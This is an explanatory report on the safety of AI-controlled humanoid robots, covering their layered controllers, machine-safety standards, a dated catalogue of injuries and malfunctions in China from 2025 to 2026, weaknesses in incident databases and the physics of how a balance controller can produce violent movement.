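# Safety of AI-controlled humanoid robots: malfunctions, violent movement and the rules that apply

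## How a humanoid robot is controlled and how machines are made safe

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose robot with a roughly human form. Many walk on two legs and must balance actively to stay upright. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a draft guideline from China's industry ministry defines humanoid robots as AI-driven machines "with human-like forms and capabilities that can autonomously perform complex tasks".

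An ordinary industrial robot is an arm on a fixed base that repeats a program inside a fence. A humanoid moves its own weight around rooms that people use, and its movements are largely learned through training. Its safety depends on how its controllers work and how far older machine-safety methods can be applied to them.

### From a command to the motors

Developers usually divide control of a humanoid robot among several layers, because a neural network large enough to interpret a request like "bring me the cup" runs too slowly to keep the robot upright.

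The top layer interprets the command. *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026) introduces HumiAct, a system in which a language model receives the instruction and a camera image and outputs an ordered list of short subtasks. For the cup, these might be to walk forward, turn left and pick up the cup. The model periodically receives new images and either keeps the current subtask, moves on to the next or revises the remaining plan. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists one robot system whose top layer runs about once a second.

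Below it sits a policy, a trained neural network that turns sensor readings into movement commands. The usual kind is a vision-language-action model. Developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further until it outputs robot actions. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa, the policy is

$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t), \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

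The control model takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint readings as input, and outputs a "chunk" of future actions. In HumiAct, each action specifies target positions for the joints, head and hands, and a direction for the body to face.

Developers use chunks partly because these models compute slowly. RT-2, the first model of this type, ran one to three times a second, whereas smooth movement takes tens of commands a second. While the robot carries out a chunk, it is briefly acting on old information. *WB-WAM* (2026) describes a policy for the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, that plans 32 steps ahead. The robot carries out the first 20 steps in one second and only then plans again from new images. If a person reaches for the same cup as the robot during that second, the current plan does not change. HumiAct shortens this delay by predicting a new 30-step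 chunk ten times a second and blending it into the old one. The US robot maker Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that the corresponding layer of its own system outputs joint targets 200 times a second.

The targets go to the balance controller, which keeps the robot upright and moves its legs. HumiAct and WB-WAM run this layer at 50 Hz, and Figure runs its version at 1,000 Hz. The controller's inputs are the targets and readings from the robot's own body, such as joint angles and torso motion. In these three systems it receives no camera image, so it cannot distinguish a person's forearm from a door frame and depends on the layers above to steer the robot clear of people.

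The lowest layer of control drives the motors. *RAPID* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the balance controller outputs a desired angle for every joint 50 times a second. A simple feedback loop compares that angle with the measured one 1,000 times a second and outputs a torque that grows with the gap between them. This loop is a short formula, and in many humanoids it is the only layer that isn't trained.

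The layers can run on separate computers. Kadam and Parsa found that, where developers name the hardware, vision-language-action models run on desktop or data-centre graphics processors or in the cloud, some of them over a network. Google's Gemini Robotics, for example, runs its large model in the cloud and a smaller decoder on the robot, with an end-to-end delay of about a quarter of a second. If the connection drops, the lower layers must still keep the robot from falling.

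### How the controllers learn

Balance controllers mostly come from reinforcement learning in simulation. A network with random initial settings controls a simulated robot, and after every step a formula assigns a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Formally it searches for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

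the expected sum of rewards $r_t$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. At $\gamma = 0.97$, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 5% of an immediate one.

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward formula with fewer than ten terms for walking, where others often use more than twenty. The robot earns reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, for lifting its feet properly and for every step without a fall. It loses reward for extreme joint positions, crossed feet, a tilted torso and abrupt changes in its commands. Each training episode ends when any part other than a foot touches the ground. No term concerns a nearby person or the force of a collision. With thousands of simulated robots running in parallel, training took 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and real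 Unitree G1 and Booster T1 robots walked using the resulting policies.

No simulator matches reality exactly, so developers randomise the simulated physics and train one policy to handle all the variants. Seo and colleagues varied friction, mass, motor response and delay, and pushed the simulated robot every five to ten seconds. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the mass of the robot's base from 2 kg below nominal to 5 kg above, and shifted the centre of mass by up to 10 cm along each axis. *PDM* (2026) gives friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.6 and horizontal pushes of up to 0.5 m/s along each axis for a robot of about 42 kg.

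These ranges roughly describe the conditions the controller was trained on. A harder shove, or a child hanging from one arm, may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training. The network still outputs joint targets. These may work, since trained policies often handle conditions somewhat beyond their training ranges, but training does not guarantee it.

Policies for handling objects learn mainly by imitation. Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), in *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, describe the method as a replacement for explicit programming: the robot learns a task from watching people or from people physically guiding it. Song and colleagues collect demonstrations through a virtual-reality system that maps the operator's torso, head and hands onto the robot's and records the result 30 times a second. The basic training method, behaviour cloning,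 then adjusts a network until its output matches the recorded action in each recorded situation. They also prove a limit on how far a policy $\pi$ that copies a teacher can fall short of the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le LT\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{fit}} + B\,\mathrm{TV}(d^{\pi}, q)\big] + \Delta_{\text{teacher}}$$

Here $J$ is the sum of rewards over $T$ decisions, without the discount. $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is the average copying error in the situations used for training, and $\Delta_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's own shortfall. $L$ measures how much reward a wrong action can lose, and $B$ caps the copying error. The middle term matters most for safety. $\mathrm{TV}(d^{\pi}, q)$ measures the difference between the situations in the training data, $q$, and those the robot gets into when it acts by itself, $d^{\pi}$. If a reach is slightly off, the hand ends up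 somewhere no demonstration put it, the next output is then a little worse, and the errors can compound. The formula bounds lost reward, so it bounds harm only if the reward accounts for harm.

Song and colleagues reduced all three terms with about an hour of further training per task on the real robot. The average success rate across four tasks, including hanging up a cup, rose from 20.51% to 89.72%, so about one attempt in ten still failed.

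The two methods can also be combined. Figure trained its balance controller in more than 200,000 parallel simulations to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. The resulting network has 10 million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Code that long can also behave unexpectedly, but an engineer can in principle find the lines that run when the left foot slips, read them and change them. The network has no such lines, because the same 10 million parameters produce its output in every situation.

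A developer can run the policy many times and count the outcomes. HumiAct completed 8 of 15 obstacle routes in simulation, and on 7 of the 15 it touched an obstacle with more than 10 newtons of force. Such counts may not hold in rooms or lighting that differ from the test. *Beyond Decoupled Control* reports that changing only the appearance of the camera images can make such policies perform worse, because they learn to rely on cues specific to their training scenes.

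### How engineers make an ordinary machine safe

In one example, an industrial arm loads parts into a press, and a worker collects the finished parts through an opening. A light curtain, a row of light beams between an emitter and a receiver, runs across the opening.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the US workplace regulator's manual for its inspectors, lists impact and crushing among the main hazards of robots, and this arm presents both. A risk assessment means finding every hazard, estimating the risk from each and judging whether it needs reducing. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains how this is done under ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which depends on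 how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is and whether a person could still avoid the harm. The assessment covers normal running, cleaning, maintenance, clearing faults and any misuse that the designer could reasonably foresee.

Designers then reduce the risk in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard by design, next add safeguards, and use warnings and instructions only where technical protection is not reasonably possible. An arm strong enough to load a press is dangerous whatever its shape, so this one needs a safeguard.

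The safeguard here is a safety function, meaning something the machine does to reduce the risk from one particular hazard to an acceptable level. In this case, it stops the arm and keeps it stopped when anything interrupts the light curtain. A sensor (the curtain) detects the hand, logic (a safety controller) processes the signal, and an actuator (the switch in the motor supply) stops the movement. The program that moves the arm is not part of this chain, so even if it is full of mistakes, the worker's hand is protected as long as the chain works and the arm can stop before the hand reaches it. The choice of safeguard depends on the hazard. Hauke and colleagues note that if the press could throw out debris, a light curtain would be useless and the opening would need a physical guard.

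Functional safety is the discipline of making such functions work with a stated reliability. ISO 13849-1 grades that reliability in performance levels (PL) from a to e, with e the most reliable. The risk assessment yields a required level, and the designer has to show that the finished function achieves it. The grade rests on a number called PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For the arm, a dangerous failure is one that leaves it moving after a hand has broken the beam, for instance because a switch has welded shut. Engineers calculate PFHD from the reliability of the components, the use of duplicate channels, the share of faults that automatic tests catch and the protection against a single cause disabling both channels at once. For a chain of parts they preferably add the values:

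$$\mathrm{PFH}_D = \mathrm{PFH}_{D,\text{sensor}} + \mathrm{PFH}_{D,\text{logic}} + \mathrm{PFH}_{D,\text{actuator}}$$

One poor component can therefore spoil the whole function. The required level also limits which devices the designer may buy. Guidance from DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, pairs level d with a "type 3" protective device. The standard for light curtains defines only types 2 and 4, so the arm would get a type 4 curtain.

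PFHD covers random hardware failures, which result from wear and chance. Systematic faults, such as a wrong specification or a software bug, are present from the design stage, and Hauke and colleagues point out that software accounts for a large proportion of them. ISO 13849-1 addresses these faults by setting requirements for how engineers specify, write and test safety-related software. The requirements are stricter at higher performance levels.

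Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three ways of stopping a machine that the electrical standard EN 60204-1 defines. A category 0 stop cuts power to the actuators at once, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and cuts the power only once it has stopped. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under power but leaves the power on afterwards. OSHA gives the example of a robot that holds still under power while a worker is inside its space and resumes when the worker has left.

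All of these stops are meant to bring the machine to a safe state, the condition it must reach when something goes wrong. The arm simply has to be motionless, with its brakes on and, if necessary, its power off, but a robot that balances on two legs falls over without power.

OSHA observes that a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant. The fence and the curtain also help to keep them nearly constant, whereas a humanoid in a kitchen or on a shared factory floor has to work in surroundings that change.

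### How many humanoids there are and where they work

Estimates of worldwide humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites nearly 25,000 from the market researcher IDC, a rise of 432%. Chinese industry bodies give much higher figures. One alliance counts over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone, and an industry report described in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) puts China's shipments above 40,000, or 97% of the world total. The bodies may be counting different machines as humanoids. The three research firms roughly agree, so 19,000 to 25,000 looks like the safer range. On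 all of these counts, most of the robots are Chinese, and ChinaTechNews gives two makers, Agibot and Unitree, about three-quarters of the market.

Governments and manufacturers are pushing hardest to deploy humanoids in factories. According to the report that Tao and Zhang cover, the industry has already moved from small trials to routine deployment. That seems early, as leading manufacturers were putting robots to work on trial factory lines in August, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), and Xinhua describes a government programme, launched in June, that aims for regular deployment by the end of 2026. Humanoids also perform in public at shows and trade fairs. For home use, Figure has shown a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, a four-minute task it completed without human help. Morgan Stanley expects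 shipments of 50,000 humanoids in China in 2026, up from its previous forecast of 28,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026).

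## Recorded incidents and what is known of their causes

Nearly all the publicly known humanoid-robot accidents happened in China, at shows or during tests, and most of the robots were made by Unitree. This doesn't show that Unitree's robots are more dangerous than others, because Unitree is one of the two makers that dominate the market, and Chinese science museums often ask for its robots by name, according to China News Weekly's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). Official investigators seldom look into these accidents, so most of the evidence is videos, press reports and statements by the people involved.

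### Robots that lost control of their movements

In February 2025 a Unitree H1, a humanoid 180 cm tall and weighing 47 kg, appeared at a festival in Tianjin in northern China. Footage shows it lurching towards spectators behind a barrier before security staff drag it back. Nobody was hurt. NDTV's *AI Robot Attacks Crowd At China Festival* reports that the organisers blamed a "robotic failure" and said the robot had passed its safety tests. That term could mean anything from a stumble to a bad sensor. The date is also uncertain, as NDTV and the Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025) give 9 February, while OODA Loop's *Tianjin Robot Incident Raises Alarm Over Public Safety and Robotics* gives 6 February.

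A video that spread in May 2025 shows another H1, hanging from a frame in a Chinese factory, suddenly flailing its arms while walking forward. Two workers dodge the blows until one gets hold of the suspension and switches the robot off. The German technology site heise, in *Malfunction*, reports no injuries and says a code error was probably the cause. *Unitree H1 Malfunction*, an entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, attributes the movements to badly tuned algorithms that kept trying to rebalance the robot. Either explanation could be right, but TechSpot noted at the time that Unitree had not commented on the cause or on whether the video was genuine.

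The third H1 case involved REK, a company developing fighting robots that people pilot through virtual-reality headsets. In July 2025 its "chief robot fighter", Cix Liv, posted a video of an H1 thrashing while it hung from a crane. The whole apparatus came down and narrowly missed the technicians. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) quotes Liv's explanation: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." Such a policy controls the legs as well as the arms. If it was trained with the robot's feet on the floor, as walking policies normally are, then its training had not covered hanging in the air.

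There is some reason for caution, because Liv also asked viewers to make the video go viral to pay for repairs, and both Ngo and Futurism raise the possibility of a publicity stunt. Still, the explanation is technically plausible, and it makes REK's own staff responsible. It might also apply to the May video, where the robot hung from a frame too, although that robot walked forward and so must have had at least some contact with the floor.

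Unlike these three robots, a humanoid in a Chengdu shopping mall injured someone, on 3 February 2026. According to the magazine 中国新闻周刊, the robot, about 1.6 m tall, left its preset path during a show, moved towards the crowd and collided with an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue bruising. Witnesses quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said that the spectator had run into the robot while trying to get out of its way, and that both fell. The maker's name did not become public, and neither account explains why the robot left its path.

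Two sprinting robots reportedly failed to stop and crashed in Beijing in August 2026, during practice for the World Humanoid Robot Games. The rules that year required the robots to run without remote control. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, describes a video in which a robot sprints past the finish line without slowing, hits a padded wall, staggers backwards and falls, with sparks flying from its hip. Landymore could not confirm that the video was genuine, though people had filmed the crash from several angles. The other robot, Unitree's new sprinting model, ran into an electrical box. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* also records a robot thrashing erratically, and lists damage only to property.

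Two later cases also ended without a reported injury. In September the Greek news site iefimerida.gr reported that an engineer in China had narrowly escaped a kick in the face while testing a Unitree robot (*Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία*, 2026). On 22 October, a day after its launch, Unitree's H2-X landed badly from a side flip at a conference in Hangzhou, fell and lost one of its lower legs. Unitree did not reply to questions, according to Global Times (*Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*, 2026). The news site Guancha notes that the company had told users in its launch video to stay at least two to three metres away (*刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿*, 2026).

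### Kicks and blows during a routine

The most serious injury in any of these reports happened on 12 November 2025 at the science museum in Xiangyang, in Hubei province. A kindergarten group was visiting while staff rehearsed a robot show that had not yet opened. The robot raised a leg and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an operating error. The company that ran the show, Anda Chuangzhan, confirmed that the robot was a Unitree.

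According to 中国新闻周刊, there was no barrier, cordon or attendant, and the operator was still in training. The family repeatedly asked for proof of the operator's qualifications but had received none when the magazine published its article. The Yangcheng Evening News reports in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) that by the end of August 2026 the family had reached a settlement and the museum was still putting on regular robot shows. Neither the museum nor the company has said which command the operator gave, so the robot may have done something other than what the operator asked. It seems more likely that the robot kicked as commanded and the child was too close.

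A case from March 2026 shows that a cordon may not be enough to protect spectators. Four humanoids were performing on a stage in a mall in Linyi, Shandong province. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly warned people to stay back, but a boy climbed over it. A robot in the middle of a martial-arts sequence struck him with its leg and injured him. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026), an article from the business outlet Yicai, reports that, according to the firm that had rented out the robots, a robot cannot interrupt the performance in time once it has received the instruction. If so, an operator who saw the boy coming could not have prevented the kick through the normal controls.

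The best-known kick happened on 1 June 2026 at an amusement park in Urumqi, in Xinjiang. A robot in a clown wig made a spinning kick close to a group of children and hit a boy in the stomach, and he doubled over in pain. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed. The entry identifies the robot only as "likely" a Unitree G1, a smaller model than the H1, and treats the cause as not established. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) has a subheading in which engineers call the robot's behaviour "as intended". The claim may well be true, because the kick does look like part of the show, but the article names no engineer, so the claim cannot be traced to a source.

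A blow to a child's face in a Shaanxi mall in March 2026 is harder to classify because the two accounts differ. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a robot that failed to detect the child and continued its dance, which would mean the dance went as planned. Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China* describes a robot that veered towards the spectators with its arms out, so it may have drifted off course. That report says only that the robot "allegedly" struck the boy.

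In December 2025 a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer while copying human movements in a test, and he crouched in pain. One headline describes him as its teleoperator, so the robot may have been copying the man it kicked. Press reports collected under OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* attribute the kick to either a delay in the copying or an error in measuring distance. If there was a delay, the robot may have copied his kick accurately but too late, when he was already within reach.

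In most of these cases, the robot would have hit the person even if its controller was working perfectly. A show routine probably runs on a motion-tracking policy, a network trained to reproduce a recorded movement while keeping the robot balanced. Unless developers add a separate system to detect people, the robot performs the recorded kick the same way whether or not a child is standing there.

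### Interference and operator error

In April 2026, a humanoid robot dancing at a university sports event in Xi'an unexpectedly hugged a female student, without injuring her. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* attributes this to program errors caused by signals from a drone. Interference could well disturb a robot that takes commands by radio, but it is unlikely to produce a hug on its own. If a drone did play a part, its signals more probably shifted or mistimed a movement already in the dance.

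Operator error can lead to either of the other kinds of accident. At REK it made a robot thrash, and in Xiangyang it apparently put a child within reach of an ordinary kick. Such errors are not surprising, because the work requires little training. Operators in China need no licence, and a former operator told 胡 that a quick learner can pick up the controls in an hour or two. Zhou Di, an engineer, says in the same article that many shows do not reduce the robots' torque or range of movement, and that staff may not have practised using the emergency stop or may not keep it within easy reach.

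The table lists the main cases by date. "Person in the way" means that the robot apparently moved as it was supposed to.

| Case | Who was hurt | Cause offered, and by whom | Confirmed by maker or operator? | Probable type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025, Tianjin festival, H1 | Nobody | "Robotic failure" (organisers) | Organisers confirmed a failure but no specific cause | Loss of control |
| May 2025, Chinese factory, H1 | Nobody | Code error (heise); faulty rebalancing (OECD) | No; Unitree had not commented | Loss of control |
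| July 2025, REK, H1 | Nobody | Full-body policy run with feet off the ground (Liv) | Yes, by REK | Loss of control after operator error |
| Nov 2025, Xiangyang museum, Unitree robot | Girl of five: four teeth lost, three stitches | Misjudged distance and operator error (museum) | Yes, by the museum | Person in the way, operator error |
| Dec 2025, test in China, G1 | Engineer: pain | Delay or distance error (press) | No known confirmation | Person in the way |
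| Feb 2026, Chengdu mall, maker unknown | Elderly spectator: bruising | None | No known confirmation | Loss of control |
| Mar 2026, Shaanxi mall | Child reportedly struck in the face | Failure to detect the child (OECD) | No known confirmation | Unclear |
| Mar 2026, Linyi mall | Boy: injury not specified | Routine could not be interrupted in time (rental firm) | Yes, by the rental firm | Person in the way |
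| Apr 2026, Xi'an university | Nobody | Drone signals (OECD) | No known confirmation | Possibly interference |
| June 2026, Urumqi park, probably a G1 | Boy: pain, no serious harm | Not established (AI Incident Database) | No known confirmation | Person in the way |
| Aug 2026, Beijing practice runs, several robots | No reported injury | Failure to slow down (Landymore) | No known confirmation | Loss of control |
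| Oct 2026, Hangzhou, H2-X | No reported injury | Bad landing, from the footage | No; Unitree did not comment | Loss of balance |

Most of the injuries came from robots that were apparently performing as planned, although the thrashing robots look the most frightening. This may be partly because the kicks happened at shows with children close to the robot, while the H1s thrashed in front of a few technicians who knew to get out of the way.

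### Whether any robot attacked someone

News headlines often call these events attacks. UNN's *Chinese Unitree robot attacked dancers during a performance in Beijing* describes a malfunction in which a robot flailed its limbs until the organisers cut its power. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, which covers the Tianjin case, notes that no injury was reported.

The word "attack" would be accurate only if the robot detected a person, selected them as a target and directed its movement at them. Signs of this would include a blow that changed course when the person moved, or a control log showing that the detection of a person led to the strike. The accounts of these cases describe neither.

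Of these incidents, the one in Tianjin looks most like a deliberate attack. OODA Loop and TechSpot both describe the robot lunging at a spectator just after people had held out their hands to it. But spectators stood all along the barrier, so almost any stumble that way would have been towards someone. In the May 2025 video, a robot flails its arms next to two workers, and heise dismisses the idea that it was being aggressive. The kick in Urumqi fits the martial-arts routine, the G1 in December was copying a man, and the robot in Xi'an hugged someone.

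One video that seemed to be stronger evidence was staged. It circulated in the summer of 2026 and supposedly showed a G1 losing control and hitting people in China. An Indonesian marketing team admitted that it had planned and filmed the scene, the Chinese outlet New Yellow River (新黄河) reported in *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (2026).

Some of the movements look aggressive because they are fast, wide and close to people, but there is no evidence in any of these cases that aggression caused them. Videos alone can't completely rule this out, and control logs would be much better evidence. The question may become harder to answer as robots take on other jobs. According to the news site 观察者网, Unitree's launch video for the H2-X shows the robot blocking a knife attack, and a robot that really did that would have to direct its movements at a particular person.

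### Why there is no injury rate

Much of the information about these cases comes through the OECD monitor, whose summaries are generated by AI and labelled as such, and contain serious errors and omissions. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* describes the REK case as a malfunction and omits Liv's admission of human error. It also counts the event as an "incident" although nobody was injured, so the monitor's incident count is not a count of injuries. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) dates the Xiangyang kick of November 2025 to August 2026. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) combines the Chengdu collision with a separate event, the fall of an XPeng robot on a stage in Shenzhen.

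The automatic labels can be unreliable, as the entry on the December 2025 kick shows. Of the 21 press reports listed under it, 16 are labelled "incident". One is labelled "hazard" on the grounds that nobody reported any harm, although two reports with almost the same headline are labelled "incident". The remaining four, including a list of technology trends for 2026, are not about the kick.

The AI Incident Database has a named human editor, and its entries use more careful wording, such as "reportedly" and "alleged", so it is the better source for what remains unknown. However, its entry on the Urumqi kick is based on five news items, and nobody has investigated the cause.

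Many accidents are probably missing from both databases. The Xiangyang kick didn't attract wide attention until nine months after it happened. The former operator who spoke to 胡 knew of colleagues whose robots had bumped into children, and heise notes that malfunctions during development don't usually become public. Experts quoted in the magazine 中国新闻周刊 want accident reporting to be mandatory for robots in malls, parks and schools, which suggests that it isn't mandatory now.

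In China, traffic police formally determine who was responsible for a road accident. Luo Sikai, a lawyer interviewed by 胡, says that robot injuries often have no comparable independent finding, so a victim who can't reach a settlement has to go to court. Insurers also have almost no past claims to work from, and Luo doubts that manufacturers will share their data. Records of accidents with ordinary industrial robots can be much more precise than any public account of the humanoid cases. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 death cycle by cycle. A worker adjusted a sensor, watched the robots complete two cycles safely, and stepped into one robot's area during the third.

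To say how dangerous humanoids are in use, one would need a rate:

$$\text{injury rate} = \frac{\text{number of injuries}}{\text{hours of operation near people}}$$

The count of injuries caused by humanoid robots is too low by an unknown amount, and nobody has published the total hours the robots have operated. Shipments are a poor substitute for those hours. If each robot shipped ran for one hour a week instead of forty, the same number of injuries would mean an hourly injury rate forty times as high. Without the hours, it is impossible to say whether humanoids are more dangerous than industrial arms, or whether they are getting safer.

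The cases are also weak evidence about safety in factories and homes. Research and education, performances and government data collection together accounted for 69% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025, according to IDC figures reported by the news site 观察者网. Incidents at shows are also more likely to become public, because audiences can film them with their phones, while factories can keep their footage private. The lack of known injuries on production lines may only mean that few humanoids have worked there so far and that outsiders rarely see them.

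## How a balance controller can produce violent movement

A balance controller reads its sensors, calculates a target angle for every joint and sends those targets to the motors, usually 50 times a second. Violent movement can start with a wrong reading, a wrong target or a motor that responds differently from its simulated version. It can also happen when every step works correctly but someone is standing within reach.

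### One control cycle

*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) gives detailed settings for a motion-tracking policy on the Unitree G1, so a control cycle can be described with actual figures. In each cycle, the policy receives the torso's turning speed, the direction of gravity relative to the torso (which gives the tilt), the angle and speed of each of 29 joints, and its own previous output. It also receives the posture and speed that the recorded movement requires at that moment, and a history of the ten preceding cycles.

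The network outputs one number, $a$, for each joint. The software scales it and adds it to the angle $\hat q$ in the recorded movement, which gives the target:

$$q^{\text{target}} = \hat q + \alpha a$$

The motor loop then turns the target into a torque:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the measured joint angle and $\dot q$ is the joint speed. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a damper that resists movement. The gains $K_p$ and $K_d$ set how strong the spring and the damper are. If the result exceeds the motor's limit, the loop reduces it to that limit.

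At the G1's shoulder, $K_p$ is 14.25 N·m per radian. A target half a radian (29°) from the arm's present position produces about 7 N·m, and a target 100° away produces 25 N·m, the joint's maximum. At the stiffer setting of 40 N·m per radian that other projects use, a gap of 36° produces full torque. If strange inputs cause the network to output a useless angle, the motor pulls towards it as hard as it would towards a good one.

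The movement changes the sensor readings, which the controller uses as inputs in the next cycle. Normally this feedback keeps the robot upright, but if a correction has the wrong effect, the feedback can make the error larger.

### From torque to hand speed

Unitree gives the H1's arm joints a maximum torque of about 75 N·m. Suppose the shoulder applies all of it to an outstretched arm with a moment of inertia of 0.5 kg·m², about that of a uniform 4 kg rod 0.6 m long. After 0.05 seconds the arm's turning speed $\omega$ and the speed $v$ of a hand 0.6 m from the shoulder are

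$$\omega = \frac{\tau t}{I} = \frac{75 \times 0.05}{0.5} = 7.5\ \text{rad/s}, \qquad v = \omega r = 7.5 \times 0.6 = 4.5\ \text{m/s}$$

The arm has turned only 11° by then, and a policy running at 50 Hz has updated its targets two or three times. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because the calculation leaves out friction, damping and gravity. It also leaves out the inertia of the motor's spinning part, which is multiplied at the joint by the square of the gear ratio, as *Booster Lab* (2026) notes in describing how to model the Booster T1.

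Torque limits differ greatly between robots and between joints:

| Joint | Unitree H1 | Unitree H1-2 | Unitree G1 | Booster T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder and elbow | 75 N·m | 120 N·m | 25 N·m | not given |
| Hip | 220 N·m | 220 N·m | 88–139 N·m | 25–45 N·m |
| Knee | 360 N·m | 360 N·m | 139 N·m | 60 N·m |
| Ankle | 59 N·m | two motors of 75 N·m | 50 N·m | not given |

The H1 and H1-2 values come from Unitree's specification. The T1 values come from measured motor curves in *Booster Lab*, and the G1 values follow from the gains and scaling factors that Amadio and Mingo Hoffman list.

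Press reports can be misleading about joint torque. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* gives the H1 a joint torque of "365 lb.ft (360 Nm)", but 360 N·m is about 266 lb·ft, so one of the figures must be wrong. Unitree gives 360 N·m for the knee, and the arms in the video have about a fifth of that.

A torque limit doesn't cap a joint's speed by itself, because the joint keeps accelerating as long as the torque lasts. The motor's own speed limit eventually stops the acceleration. On the T1, the knee's limit is 12.57 rad/s. An arm joint with the same limit could swing a hand 0.6 m from the joint at up to 7.5 m/s.

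### Why a suspended robot might thrash

REK said its robot thrashed because staff had run a full-body policy with the robot's feet off the ground. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes the physics of a leg as having two modes, one for swinging freely and one for standing on the ground and pushing against it. This could matter because both legs of a hanging robot stay in the first mode.

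When a robot hangs from a rope, its feet carry no load, but the policy may have no input that shows this directly. In Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's setup, the networks that receive information about foot contact are used only during training. The policy that controls the robot gets tilt, turning speed and joint readings. A rope rarely holds a robot perfectly upright and still, so these readings can look like those of a standing robot that has begun to tip over.

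The policy then outputs the correction that worked in training, perhaps a new ankle and hip angle. On a floor, the floor would push back against the foot and rotate the torso towards upright, but in the air the foot swings and the torso stays tilted. The next inputs therefore contain the same tilt, unusual leg positions and a large previous output. During training, a tilt that persisted after a correction usually meant a heavy load, a slippery floor or another push, and a stronger correction or a quick step earned reward, so the policy is likely to correct harder.

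The legs move fast because motors strong enough to lift the whole robot now move only the legs. Every swing of a leg turns the torso the opposite way, and the rope pulls it back. The measured turning speed rises, and the policy reacts with more movement, which raises the speed again. With a full-body policy, the arms move this way too.

Someone who was there reported the trigger in the REK case, but the steps that follow it are inferred from how such policies work. No published log of the robot's tilt, targets and torques confirms them. Fox News asked Unitree about the case and got no answer. The robot's model is also uncertain, as Futurism identifies it as a G1 and others as an H1, whose arms are three times as strong.

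The evidence is weaker still for the H1 that flailed in a factory in May 2025. New Atlas notes that a tether held the robot by its head and suggests that the robot may have reacted to an apparent fall, but Unitree had not confirmed this. New Atlas also says the staff may have run a program that didn't work as they expected, while heise suspected an error in the code.

Setup instructions are consistent with this account. AgiBot's *Startup Guide* tells users to lower a suspended robot until both feet fully touch the ground before switching on the mode that balances it. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1*, a distributor's guide, has the H1 hang in a ready position and then touch the floor before it enters the mode for movement. Neither guide explains this order, which may only be meant to prevent a fall when someone releases the rope. Four-legged robots can flail too. The University of Melbourne's *robot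 dog setup* warns that its robot's limbs will flail if it fails to power on properly, and that restraining it is dangerous.

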